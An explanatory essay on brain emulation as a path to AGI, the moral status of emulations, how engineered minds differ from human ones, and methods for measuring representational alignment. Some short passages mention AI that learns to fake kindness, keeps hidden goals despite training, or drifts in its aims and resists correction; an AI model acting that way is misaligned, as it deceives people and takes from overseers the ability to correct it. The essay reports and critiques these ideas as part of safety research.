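Some critics think brain emulation research does more harm than good. Researchers will be able to emulate parts of the brain long before they can emulate all of it, because some cells, regions and processes are much easier to measure than others. Partial emulations could reveal why human learning is so powerful without reproducing human values. AI companies could then use these discoveries to build other kinds of AGI sooner. On this view, the research does harm until it has almost completely succeeded, and most projects will stop before then.

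The usual way of filling gaps in the data adds to the worry. A team that didn't know how synapses change could train an artificial learning rule until the emulation performed well. But competence is easier to score than resemblance to a particular person, so the emulation might pass as that person for half a minute and then become more alien while staying intelligent.

Critics who expect emulation to come too late tend to think the danger of it speeding up AGI is exaggerated. By one rough estimate, spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day, since neuroscience now contributes so little to AI. Others reply that neuroscience has contributed little because nobody has come close to emulating a brain, so its record can't show what would happen if someone did. Both sides could be right, since a small project today might have almost no effect, while a large one near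 completion could reveal a lot about how to build AGI.

An emulation team could try to avoid the danger by leaving out learning, but an emulation with frozen synapses would be of little use. The team could also work in secret, but it would have to do so for many years. The weakest step in the argument for harm is the assumption that brain algorithms would help companies that already have effective methods. Still, a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs, so the brain may well have algorithms that those companies could use.

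### Drives first, cortex later

Researchers could advance some parts of brain research before others. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, supports better maps of the brain's wiring but hopes that researchers reverse-engineer the cortex "later rather than sooner". He argues that a working copy of the cortex without social drives could be dangerous, while understanding the drives alone would not enable anyone to build an AGI. He would therefore put off work on the cortex's learning algorithm until researchers know how to use it safely.

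Wiring maps might suit this order, because they should reveal more about the brain's reward system than about its learning algorithms. If evolution wired a drive into the hypothalamus, a map could show which signals feed into it and where its outputs go. In the cortex, much of the wiring reflects what one animal has learned, and a map of dead tissue doesn't show the learning rule that produced that wiring. But in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne complain that existing maps of mammalian brains omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social life. They want these structures mapped because current training methods correct an AI's outward behaviour but may leave its hidden goals unchanged.

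In the laboratory, researchers can to a surprising extent study how the brain learns from rewards without studying how it determines what is rewarding. Someone who studies how rats learn needs one thing that rats like and one that they dislike, such as cheese and an electric shock, but doesn't need to know why rats like cheese. Byrnes's impression is that neuroscientists have published thousands of papers on the first subject and almost none directly on the second. The fields are already separate, but most of the effort is going into research on learning, which he would postpone.

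The separation gets harder as the work approaches a usable design. Byrnes's account of friendship relies on a predictor that learns from experience, so a full description of the drive includes some of the learning machinery. That predictor is far simpler than the cortex, and publishing it would presumably reveal little. Testing the drive is a bigger problem. Engineers could try it in an existing reinforcement learning system, but a reward that makes a weak learner kind might teach a stronger one to fake kindness. The final test would therefore need a learner about as capable as the one Byrnes wants to delay.

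Research on drives isn't always harmless either. Curiosity is a drive, and a better version of it could make an AI learn faster. The microscopes and tracing software that map the hypothalamus can also map the cortex, and researchers who choose to study drives first can't stop others from using their tools to study something else.

Investors have good reason to prefer work on the cortex, because a company can sell efficiency more easily than a theory of compassion. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that Flourish raised the money at a $2.5 billion valuation to develop brain-inspired models that use much less power than large language models. Following Byrnes's order would therefore require either an agreement among funders or a lot of money for research on drives. Funding research on drives seems the better option, because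 it could still help if AGI comes from ordinary AI methods, whereas delaying work on the cortex would then achieve very little.

### Whether the machine could suffer

If suffering depends on what a brain does rather than what it is made of, a faithful emulation of a person could suffer. Most people think a being's suffering matters morally, whatever kind of being it is. Developers would then have duties to the emulation as well as to everyone it might affect.

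Someone who thinks that consciousness requires living tissue would reject the first step. Talking to the emulation couldn't settle whether it was conscious, because it reproduces the original person's outputs and would therefore claim to be conscious either way. Its claim would still be stronger evidence than a language model's, since it would reach the claim by the same internal steps as a person does. A language model might claim to be conscious only because people have written it so often.

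If a human-like AGI had moral status, many safety measures would be hard to justify. Developers restart ordinary AI systems, alter their goals, test them in deceptive situations and delete those that fail. Doing the same to an emulated person could amount to imprisonment, brainwashing or killing. Even reducing the computing power an emulation needs might require running it through years of experience to produce training data for a smaller model. The first successful human emulation would probably follow failed ones, some of which might be in distress and unable to say so.

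A brain-like AGI that isn't a copy of a particular person could raise the same problem. If Byrnes is right about compassion, a machine may need something like pain of its own before it can respond to anyone else's. The designers would then be making the machine safer for people by making it able to suffer. Perhaps an internal signal could serve the same purpose without feeling like anything, but nobody knows how to check whether a machine feels it.

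Moral status can also count in favour of emulation. If an emulation is a person, a good life for it has value in itself, and a dying patient might reasonably want to be emulated. These are reasons to build emulations even if they do not make AI safer, but they are not reasons to hurry.

### Copying human faults

A machine that copied human motives would probably copy ambition and prejudice too. Mineault and colleagues suggest that researchers who understood human reward functions could screen out aggression, power-seeking and flattery. But researchers would first have to find the circuits responsible, and some of those circuits may also support good behaviour, as the desire for admiration seems to. It is even less clear that anyone could remove ambition from an emulation of a person and still have the same person.

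An AI that doesn't copy the brain's design can still have human faults. Language models, for example, learn human errors of judgment from text. The useful comparison is therefore between the faults each approach inherits, and those of a brain emulation would at least be familiar.

Human faults could do more harm in a more powerful mind. Old age, the need for sleep and other ambitious people all limit what one ambitious person can do. An emulation of that person might not age or need sleep, and its copies might outnumber its rivals. Different people can often catch one another's mistakes, but copies of one person would be worse at this because they start with the same blind spots.

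An AGI could also share human motives without wanting what is good for humans. Two brothers who both want the throne are dangerous to each other because they have the same ambition. Mineault and colleagues make a similar point about species that compete for the same niche, and suggest that people and AI would do better in complementary roles. An AGI that cared about human welfare but had no interest in status would be less human than an emulation, and probably easier to live with.

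### Facts and values

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Researchers could give the same artificial compassion drive to a series of increasingly capable learners and see whether the compassion lasts. If it disappeared as the learners improved, there would be much less reason to study human drives first. Researchers could also check whether new AI systems use discoveries from brain-mapping projects. If many of these discoveries turned up, that would support the view that partial emulations are dangerous, and if none did after several large projects, that would count against it.

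Other disagreements are moral and would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts. Suppose that an emulation programme would reduce the chance of human extinction from 10% to 8%, but would first create a thousand failed emulations that suffered badly. In a population of eight billion, that reduction means 160 million fewer expected deaths, so someone who judges by expected deaths would probably go ahead, while someone who thinks it wrong to create people in order to use them this way would refuse.

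People also disagree about who should run the world in the future. Some would prefer uploaded people, with all their jealousies, to gentler machines that had never loved anyone or laughed at a joke. Others would choose the machines. Whether an emulation feels anything is a question of fact, but perhaps no experiment can answer it. Before switching on the first emulation, developers will have to make a moral choice about how much risk of cruelty to accept while that question is open.

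## Why evolved and engineered minds come to differ

Developers who don't copy the brain may build an AGI with a mind quite unlike a person's. How different it is depends partly on how many kinds of mind are possible, which the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman considered in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984). "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind," he wrote, in a passage that Ball (2022) quotes in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman wanted researchers to compare the abilities of people, animals and machines, and the software-like designs behind them, rather than look for one line between things with minds and things without.

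The range of possible minds is very large. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes extraterrestrials, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone could build. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats all minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many. The first AGI could still be close to us, because shared constraints can limit which designs get built. Infinitely many bridges are possible, for example, but engineers build only a few kinds because every bridge has to carry its load under the same gravity.

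In later work, Sloman paired the space of designs with a space of niches, which are sets of requirements a design might have to meet. Several designs can succeed in one niche, each with its own trade-offs. He also expected sharp breaks in both spaces, so minds may not form a smooth scale from worm to human to AGI. In these terms, people and AI systems occupy different niches because they have different bodies, learn from different objectives and work under different limits. They may also differ in design, meeting the same requirement by different internal methods.

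### Bodies and senses

A person learns what a flower is by smelling and touching flowers as well as hearing the word, while a language model learns mostly from the words around "flower". Those words reveal a lot, including that people like flowers. But writers leave out what readers already know from having bodies, and few sentences mention what the torso does when someone lifts a box. So a model trained on text should learn more about how people feel about things than about how they handle them.

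Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this on 4,442 English words. People had already rated the words on 18 features in two large surveys. Seven features covered emotion and general properties, such as pleasantness and size, six covered the senses, and five covered movements of body parts. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, all now long out of date, much the same instructions as the human raters.

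They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if a model ranks the words in the same order as people do and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For pleasantness, the correlations were 0.93 for GPT-4, 0.90 for GPT-3.5, 0.87 for Gemini and 0.78 for PaLM. GPT-4 reached 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm. Correlations were generally weaker for the senses and movement, but GPT-4 agreed with people more about touch than about how much in control a word makes them feel (0.63).

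People also disagree with one another, so the researchers checked whether each model resembled individual people as closely as those people resembled each other. These are the comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model did worse:

| Features | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion and general properties | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Body movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

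GPT-4 accounts for every success in the bottom two rows. It was trained on images as well as text, and its largest gains over GPT-3.5 were on features that people associate with sight. The strength of that association explained 70% of the variation in those gains, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, which was trained only on text, performed about as well as GPT-4. This makes it doubtful that images were the main reason for GPT-4's improvement.

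The ratings may also overstate how closely the models' concepts match human ones. At least some of the instructions asked the models to estimate what people think, and someone who has never smelled a rose can still guess that people rate it highly for smell. People born blind have colour concepts much like those of sighted people, learned largely from language. The study is good evidence that text leaves gaps in the information a model has about bodies, but weaker evidence about whether a model without those gaps would represent a flower as we do.

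### What training rewards

Evolution rewarded our ancestors for surviving and having children, while the first stage of a language model's training rewards it for predicting the next token. Thomas McCoy and his colleagues reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that this training should affect everything a model does. They predicted that a model would be more accurate when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

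A simplified way to see why is to treat the model as weighing up possible answers by Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

Suppose a model is decoding a cipher whose correct answer is a rare word. Its reading of the letters favours that word over a common one by 100 to 1, but if the common word is 1,000 times as frequent in text, the combined odds favour the wrong answer by 10 to 1. Working through the cipher letter by letter might strengthen the model's evidence to 100,000 to 1, and the combined odds would then favour the right answer by 100 to 1.

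The early results fitted the prediction. One task was to swap each article in a sentence with a neighbouring word. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were most accurate when the swapped sentence was grammatical, and the direction of the swap mattered much less.

These models have since been superseded, but the effect persisted for a while after them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested a preview of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. When it decoded ciphers that shift every letter by a fixed number of places, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more tokens on the improbable ones. However, o1 had nearly overcome a related weakness, poor performance on rare versions of common tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost perfectly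 (99.9%), but a gap between common and rare versions reappeared on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

A model's bias toward probable text can also show up in its reasoning. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, asked QwQ-32B, another early reasoning model, to decode ciphers that concealed nonsense words. It often doubted its answers because they looked wrong, and it ran out of tokens without settling on one. Many people would hesitate too, since most ciphers hide real messages.

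More recent models still do much better on familiar material. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 programming problems. The best models solved all 80 in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in five obscure programming languages, even with the documentation provided. However, these languages are awkward by design, and one of them, Whitespace, consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Rarity can't be the whole explanation for the low scores, because models did better in Befunge-98, which has 86 public projects tagged on GitHub, than in Brainfuck, which has 2,028. The benchmark also tests unfamiliar tasks rather than improbable answers.

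Later stages of training add new objectives, which can change how a model interprets ordinary words. People often take "some of the guests left" to mean that not all of them did, though logically "some" allows for all. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) measured how often several models did the same at different stages of training. The base version of one, OLMo-3, chose the everyday reading 75.6% of the time. This fell to 39.7% after training on examples of step-by-step reasoning, but was 78.2% after reinforcement learning on mathematics from the same base. In another model, training on a stronger model's reasoning coincided with a rise from 41.0% to 85.9%. So reasoning training doesn't always make a model more literal, and we can't tell how a system will interpret a sentence just from knowing that it began as a text predictor.

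### Short lives and slow speech

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the psychologist Thomas Griffiths traced much of human intelligence to three limits. People have little time, so they must learn from few examples. Their brains have limited computing power and can hold only a few items in mind at once, so they break problems into parts. They can't copy what they know into another person's brain, so they depend on language and teaching to build up knowledge over generations.

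An experiment that Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith published in 2008 shows how such limits can shape what people know. They invented random names for 27 moving coloured shapes and taught a volunteer some of them. The volunteer then had to name all 27, including shapes whose names they had never seen, and the next volunteer learned from those answers. After ten people, the names had become much easier to learn. When the experimenters removed duplicate names along the way, parts of each name came to stand for a colour, a shape or a movement, though nobody had set out to design such a system. Names that fitted a pattern survived because people could remember or guess them.

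A language model could easily keep 27 arbitrary names in its context, so it would be under much less of this pressure. It is also less limited in how much it can read. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read. Dolgikh (2024), in *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence*, points out that animals lack the resources to store everything they sense, and suggests that a system without such constraints could become an enormous database that seems intelligent as long as new inputs resemble old ones. This is a reasonable worry about systems with huge memories, but it doesn't describe current language models well, because they have far too few weights to store all their training text word for word.

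Copying is where the two kinds of mind differ most. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each contains

70 × 10⁹ × 16 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² bits

A network connection carrying 10 billion bits a second could transfer 1.1 trillion bits of an AI model's weights in about two minutes. Human speech, at 39 bits a second, would take about 900 years. An AI system can therefore pass on a skill without putting it into words, and may have less need for concepts that are easy to teach.

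Griffiths's account explains why human habits are useful under human limits, but it doesn't show that a mind with other limits would lack those habits. Reasoning models are tightly limited in different resources from people, yet they also break problems into steps, partly because people do so in their writing and partly because a network can do only so much computation for each token.

### The same sum by another method

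Two systems can also give the same answer by different methods. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They approximated the network with a more readable one made of "features", each of which responds to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then mapped which features influence which others, and tested the map by suppressing a feature and seeing what changed.

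For this sum, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates the total at around 92. The other computes only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give 95. Numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so this works as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

The schoolbook method of carrying has to finish one column before starting the next, whereas a network can run the two paths in parallel across its layers. That is probably one reason training produced them. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1. It had presumably learned to add by being trained to predict correct sums, and learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it.

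People can be wrong about their own methods too. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None of them gave its position as the reason. The circuit is also less alien than it first appears, because someone who notices that 36 + 59 must be a little under 100 combines an estimate with exact digits, as the circuit does. This is one case from an old model, and the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts that the team tried. Still, the case shows that a correct answer and a familiar explanation are poor evidence that a model used a human procedure.

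### What pulls them together

All minds that act in the physical world have to deal with the same objects, light and gravity. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina, because that arrangement works well for forming an image. But the details can differ. The nerve fibres of our retinas run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit the eye, while those of an octopus run behind. Similarly, an AGI would need some way to represent that glass breaks, but it might not use anything like our concept of glass. However, some researchers find that different AI models represent things in increasingly similar ways, though how similar depends on how similarity is measured.

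Human writing is a more direct influence. It explains how GPT-3.5 could rank words by pleasantness almost as people do without having people's experiences. People also have small working memories, so they write in short sentences, divide textbooks into chapters, and explain things one step at a time. A model that learns to predict such writing picks up some of these ways of organising a problem.

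Developers also train models on human approval. A common method rewards the model for

r − β × KL

where r is a prediction of how much people would like the answer, KL measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the earlier version, and β sets the penalty for moving. Xu and colleagues note that raters have bodies, so their judgments could give a model some knowledge that text lacks. But they expect the effect to be small, because the penalty keeps the model close to what it learned from text.

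Training a model on approval doesn't always make it more human either. *Entertain, then Cancel* found that the everyday reading of "some" fell from 46.2% to 14.1% in the language model Tülu-3 during preference tuning, which trains a model on which of two answers a judge prefers. The judge was largely another AI model, so this isn't a clean test of human approval. But even human judges would reward answers they like, and a model might produce those answers without sharing the concepts behind them.

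The physical world will keep constraining any AGI that acts in it. Human writing and approval will influence models only as long as developers keep using them in training, and that influence could weaken as models learn more from automatically scored tasks or from other models.

### Whether the gap would keep growing

Serge Dolgikh, a computer scientist in Kyiv, thinks that an AGI able to form its own aims would move steadily further from us. His argument starts with a system that tries out variations of itself and keeps whatever succeeds in its environment. Let Ω measure success, V be all the variations open to the system, and V_R be those that remain after people impose restrictions. Then

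max Ω over V ≥ max Ω over V_R

because removing options can't improve the best one available. Dolgikh infers that the most capable systems will be those that evolve most freely.

Such a system would learn to form intentions, since picturing a desired result and planning a route to it is an effective way to handle complex tasks. It would also need an overall imperative, such as survival, to guide its choices. If the imperative is too narrow, it rules out useful adaptations, and if it is as vague as "attain maximum goodness", it gives no direction. Dolgikh's solution is that the system keeps reinterpreting its imperative as it develops. Its aims could then drift away from ours, and because machines change much faster than biological species, the distance d would grow as

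d = d₀ + f(Δr)

where d₀ is the initial gap and Δr is the difference in the rates of progress. He expects this to begin once a system has a permanent memory for its own aims and detailed models of itself and its surroundings. Even if it stayed benevolent, it might not do what we would like.

The inequality is correct, but it concerns the best option that exists, and a real search finds only some of the options. Suppose that one design in a million works and developers can test a thousand. An unrestricted search has a 0.1% chance of finding it. If a restriction narrows the field to a thousand designs that include the working one, they are certain to find it. Convolutional networks benefited from this kind of restriction. Dolgikh also treats human rules as external to the environment a system adapts to. But if people pay for a system, supervise it and can switch it off, pleasing them is a large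 part of succeeding, at least until the system no longer depends on them.

The step from changing intentions to changing the imperative is weaker. Dolgikh points out that the drive to survive can't specify which food an animal should eat. This shows that an animal needs flexible means, but it is still trying to survive. Human beings are better evidence for his view. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet many people now use contraception and devote their lives to music or their friends. So a learner's aims can differ from what it was selected for, although in humans this took a change of surroundings, not a deliberate reinterpretation of any imperative.

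The formula for distance requires even more assumptions. It combines abilities, values and worldviews into one number on a scale that nobody has defined, as Dolgikh more or less acknowledges. Minds that develop at different speeds also don't necessarily develop in different directions, since a system could become vastly better at physics than any person while its values barely changed.

Correction matters as well. Suppose that a system's values drift by an amount s between one round of training and the next, and that each round removes a fraction k of the gap that existed before:

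new gap = (1 − k) × old gap + s

The gap then levels off at s/k. With s = 1 and k = 0.1, it settles at 10, or at 50 if drift becomes five times as fast. Steady drift makes the gap grow forever only if correction stops altogether (k = 0). Dolgikh's conclusion therefore requires drift that keeps accelerating, or a system that people can no longer correct. The second possibility seems more serious, because a system with its own aims might resist correction, and people can only correct a gap they notice.

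Researchers could test part of this now by letting copies of the same AI agent work for months with permanent memories, regularly retraining some on human judgments and leaving the others alone. Dolgikh's case would look much stronger if the untouched copies drifted steadily away from people's judgments, and if the drift was faster in more capable models. It would look weaker if they drifted no further than the retrained copies.

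## Measuring how closely machine representations match human ones

Researchers compare a machine's picture of the world with ours by checking whether both treat the same things as similar and different. For example, a person and a machine can both treat a dog as more like a wolf than like a car. The degree to which the two agree is called representational alignment. Researchers compare these relations rather than individual parts because no neuron in a brain corresponds to any particular number in a network.

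### Representational similarity analysis

The usual method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), has four steps:

1. Choose a set of things and present them to both systems.
2. For each system, measure how different each pair of things is. People can rate pairs from 0 to 10, or drag pictures around a screen so that similar ones lie close together. For a network, researchers record one layer's response to each picture as a list of numbers, then check how weakly the lists correlate.
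3. Arrange each system's results in a table, with a row and a column for every thing.
4. Calculate how well the two tables agree.

For the last step, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs. This matters because a person's ratings and a network's distances have different units. Here is an example with invented numbers for a dog, a wolf, a car and a bicycle, where 0 means identical:

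| Pair | Human difference | Human rank | Model difference | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog–wolf | 0.10 | 1 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Car–bicycle | 0.30 | 2 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Dog–bicycle | 0.80 | 3 | 0.90 | 5 |
| Wolf–bicycle | 0.85 | 4 | 0.95 | 6 |
| Dog–car | 0.90 | 5 | 0.70 | 3 |
| Wolf–car | 0.95 | 6 | 0.80 | 4 |

If d is the gap between a pair's two ranks, the squares of the six gaps add up to 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 18. With N = 6 pairs, Spearman's correlation is

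ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / N(N² − 1) = 1 − 6(18)/210 ≈ 0.49

A perfect match would score 1, so 0.49 suggests only moderate agreement. But both the person and the model group the dog with the wolf and the car with the bicycle, and both rate every animal as very different from every vehicle. They differ on finer points, such as which vehicle is slightly more like an animal, which is the bicycle for the person and the car for the model.

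A much stranger model could get the same score. Suppose it orders the pairs exactly as the person does, except that it swaps dog–car with car–bicycle. Those pairs are three ranks apart, so the squared differences add up to 9 + 9 = 18 and the score is again 0.49. But this model treats a car as more like a dog than like a bicycle. The score measures only how much the two orderings disagree, not what kind of disagreement it is.

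Four objects are also far too few to rule out chance. If we keep the first model's numbers and shuffle the names of its objects, 7 of the 24 possible arrangements (including the original) score at least 0.49. Real studies use many more objects, but chance can still inflate their scores.

### The odd one out

Another way to measure similarity is to show someone three objects and ask which is the odd one out. In one project, 12,340 people made 4.7 million such choices about photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) put the same questions to two models that are now long out of date. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 descriptions of the objects and gave Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 photographs.

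The researchers then looked for a small set of hidden dimensions that could explain each system's choices. Suppose there are only two dimensions, "animal" and "green", and a system represents a frog as (2, 3), a dog as (2, 0) and a leaf as (0, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a similarity of 4 for frog and dog, 9 for frog and leaf, and 0 for dog and leaf. The frog and the leaf are the most similar pair, so the dog is the odd one out. If we double every "animal" value, the frog and the dog score 16, and the leaf becomes the odd one out. Two systems can therefore have the same dimensions but choose differently because they weight those dimensions differently.

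Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match the 66 that earlier research had found in people:

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own new choices that its dimensions predicted | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest score possible, given the system's inconsistency | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects that the dimensions placed in the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
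| Dimensions that correlated above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |

Random guessing would predict a third of the choices, so a few dozen dimensions capture most of what is predictable in all three cases. Many of the dimensions are easy to name, such as food, animals and electronics. They overlap with people's dimensions less closely than the last row might suggest, because two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variation.

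People had dimensions for red, black, white and tube-shaped things that neither model had. The models instead had narrow categories, such as headwear or frozen treats, and ChatGPT-3.5 separated livestock from wild animals. People can tell a cow from a lion, but the difference seems to affect their choices less than the model's.

The same model can look more or less human depending on how researchers examine it. Du and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL, a small open model, to pick the odd one out among 48 objects, and the resulting similarities correlated with people's at 0.70. When they calculated similarities from activity in the part of the model that processes images, the correlation was 0.42. The rest of the model may add knowledge about the objects, or the question itself may prompt a more human answer. For Llama 3.1, which saw only text, the two methods gave nearly the same result (0.51 and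 0.49).

### The same choice for different reasons

Networks that only classify images also differ from people. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied VGG-16, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Because it can't answer questions, they used its responses to 24,102 photographs to calculate which pair was most similar in each of 20 million trios. They found 70 dimensions behind the network's choices and 68 behind people's.

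Ordinary RSA gave a correlation of 0.55 between the two similarity tables. To interpret this correlation, two experts labelled every dimension as visual, semantic (about what a thing is), mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. Most human dimensions were semantic, while VGG-16's were mostly visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same tendency as VGG-16.

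Even dimensions that looked alike differed in content. Both people and VGG-16 had an "animal" dimension, but some animals scored low on the network's dimension, while cages and mesh scored high. Photographs of animals often include cages, so the network may have learned to treat the two as part of the same thing.

Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. In a sizeable share of the trios, people and the network picked the same object but relied on different dimensions. This is the study's best evidence that agreement can be misleading, because a network that agrees with people on familiar photographs might still disagree with them about an animal in an unusual place.

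These results are compatible with Du's because the two studies compared the same human choices with different machines. People give more weight to colour and shape than a language model given only descriptions does, and less than a network trained only to label pictures. The labels also depend partly on judgment. The two experts agreed on about 82% of the dimensions, and a third settled the rest. AI models can't yet replace such experts. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), labels derived from three recent models' descriptions of 1,059 dimensions matched the human majority only 52% of the time.

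### Training models towards human judgments

If a model's similarities differ from ours, developers can train it to match them. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, began with SigLIP, a model that had learned from pictures and their captions. They looked for a table of weights W and a list of numbers b that would turn its representation x of each picture into

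x′ = Wx + b

so that the new similarities matched people's odd-one-out choices. This raised its agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%. People's own inconsistency limits the possible agreement to about 66.7%, a limit that researchers call the noise ceiling.

Human choices are expensive to collect, so the team used the adjusted model to label 10 million new trios of photographs with the probability of each answer, then trained several other vision models on those labels. To test these models, the researchers asked 473 people about three types of trio: three very different things, three things of one kind, and two things of one kind with one of another.

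| Trio | Agreement with people before training | After training | How well people agreed with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three very different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three things of one kind | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two of one kind, one of another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before the additional training, most models were good at telling one kind of thing from another, which is close to what many of them had already learned to do. But when comparing very different things, the weakest models did little better than guessing. One model treated lizards as similar to some plants and fruit because the photographs shared textures, colours or backgrounds. After the additional training, it grouped lizards with other animals.

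The trained models seem to beat people in the first row, where the answer key was the choice most people made and each person was compared with the majority of the others. A model that learns the typical opinion can match the majority more often than a person with some unusual opinions does, so a higher score doesn't mean the model is more humanlike than a person.

Training also made the models' uncertainty more like people's. Before training, the models' uncertainty about trios of very different things had almost no relation to how long people took to respond, but afterwards the two correlated at about 0.5. Nobody had trained the models on response times, so this is good evidence that they had learned more than a list of answers. They also became better at ordinary tasks. When they classified pictures after seeing one example of each class, their accuracy improved in 32 of 40 tests.

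Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that their method ignores context and differences between people or cultures, and that perfectly imitating human judgment may not be desirable. Also, once developers have trained a model to match people's similarity judgments, a high score on similar questions shows that the training worked but is weaker evidence that the model would agree with people about anything else.

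### Categories without typical members

People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether language models organise their concepts this way. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, and examined the internal representations of more than 40 models. The method requires access to a model's internals, so they couldn't include closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

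The researchers used a program to group each model's representations into clusters, then compared the clusters with human categories using a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. In their best layers, the models averaged about 0.55. BERT, a small model from 2018 that learns by filling in missing words, scored 0.60 and matched or outperformed models a hundred times its size.

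The models did much worse on typicality. If a model's concept of a bird resembles ours, "robin" should lie closer to "bird" than "penguin" does. But for most models, the correlation between closeness to the category name and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. BERT again did better, at 0.38.

Shani and colleagues explain the difference as a trade-off between compression and detail. Treating all birds alike saves information, but loses what distinguishes a penguin. They score a set of groups by

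L = complexity + β × distortion

where distortion is how widely the members of each group are spread, β sets how much that matters, and lower scores are better. Complexity is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is:

log₂ n − (1/n) Σ s log₂ s

for n items in groups of size s. Putting our dog and wolf in one group and our car and bicycle in another gives 2 − ¼(2 + 2) = 1 bit. One group of four gives 0 bits, and four groups of one give 2.

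The models' clusters scored better than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour compression, while people keep "inefficient" detail because it helps them reason flexibly. The scores only weakly support this conclusion. The clustering program is designed to minimise the spread within each group, but nobody chose the human categories to minimise spread in a network. If the researchers measured both in the model's own representation, as the formula seems to require, the human categories were almost certain to score worse.

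The typicality result is better evidence of a difference, but it depends on reading representations instead of asking questions. A model could correctly answer that robins are more typical birds than penguins even if its representation of "robin" isn't especially close to that of "bird". Qwen2-VL's two scores suggest that a model's answers and representations can differ widely.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

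These studies all treat similarity to people as varying between models. But if every capable model ended up with the same accurate representation of the world, an AGI might share much of our picture of it whatever its design. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks are already "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even when their data and objectives differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the hypothesis, images and text are like the shadows, and models trained on them learn to represent the world that produced them.

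Huh and colleagues measure convergence between two models by listing each item's k nearest neighbours in each model's representation. The score is the fraction of neighbours that the two lists share, averaged over all items. If three of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, that photograph scores 0.3.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly. They also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures a vision model represented as similar, even though many of the language models had not been trained on pictures. But even the best pairs of models scored only about 0.16 out of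 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that score reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

Representations may converge for three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. A larger network can represent more solutions, so the best one is more likely to be among them. Networks also tend to favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

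In their idealised account, the shared representation reflects how often events occur together. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) sets out the measure they use:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

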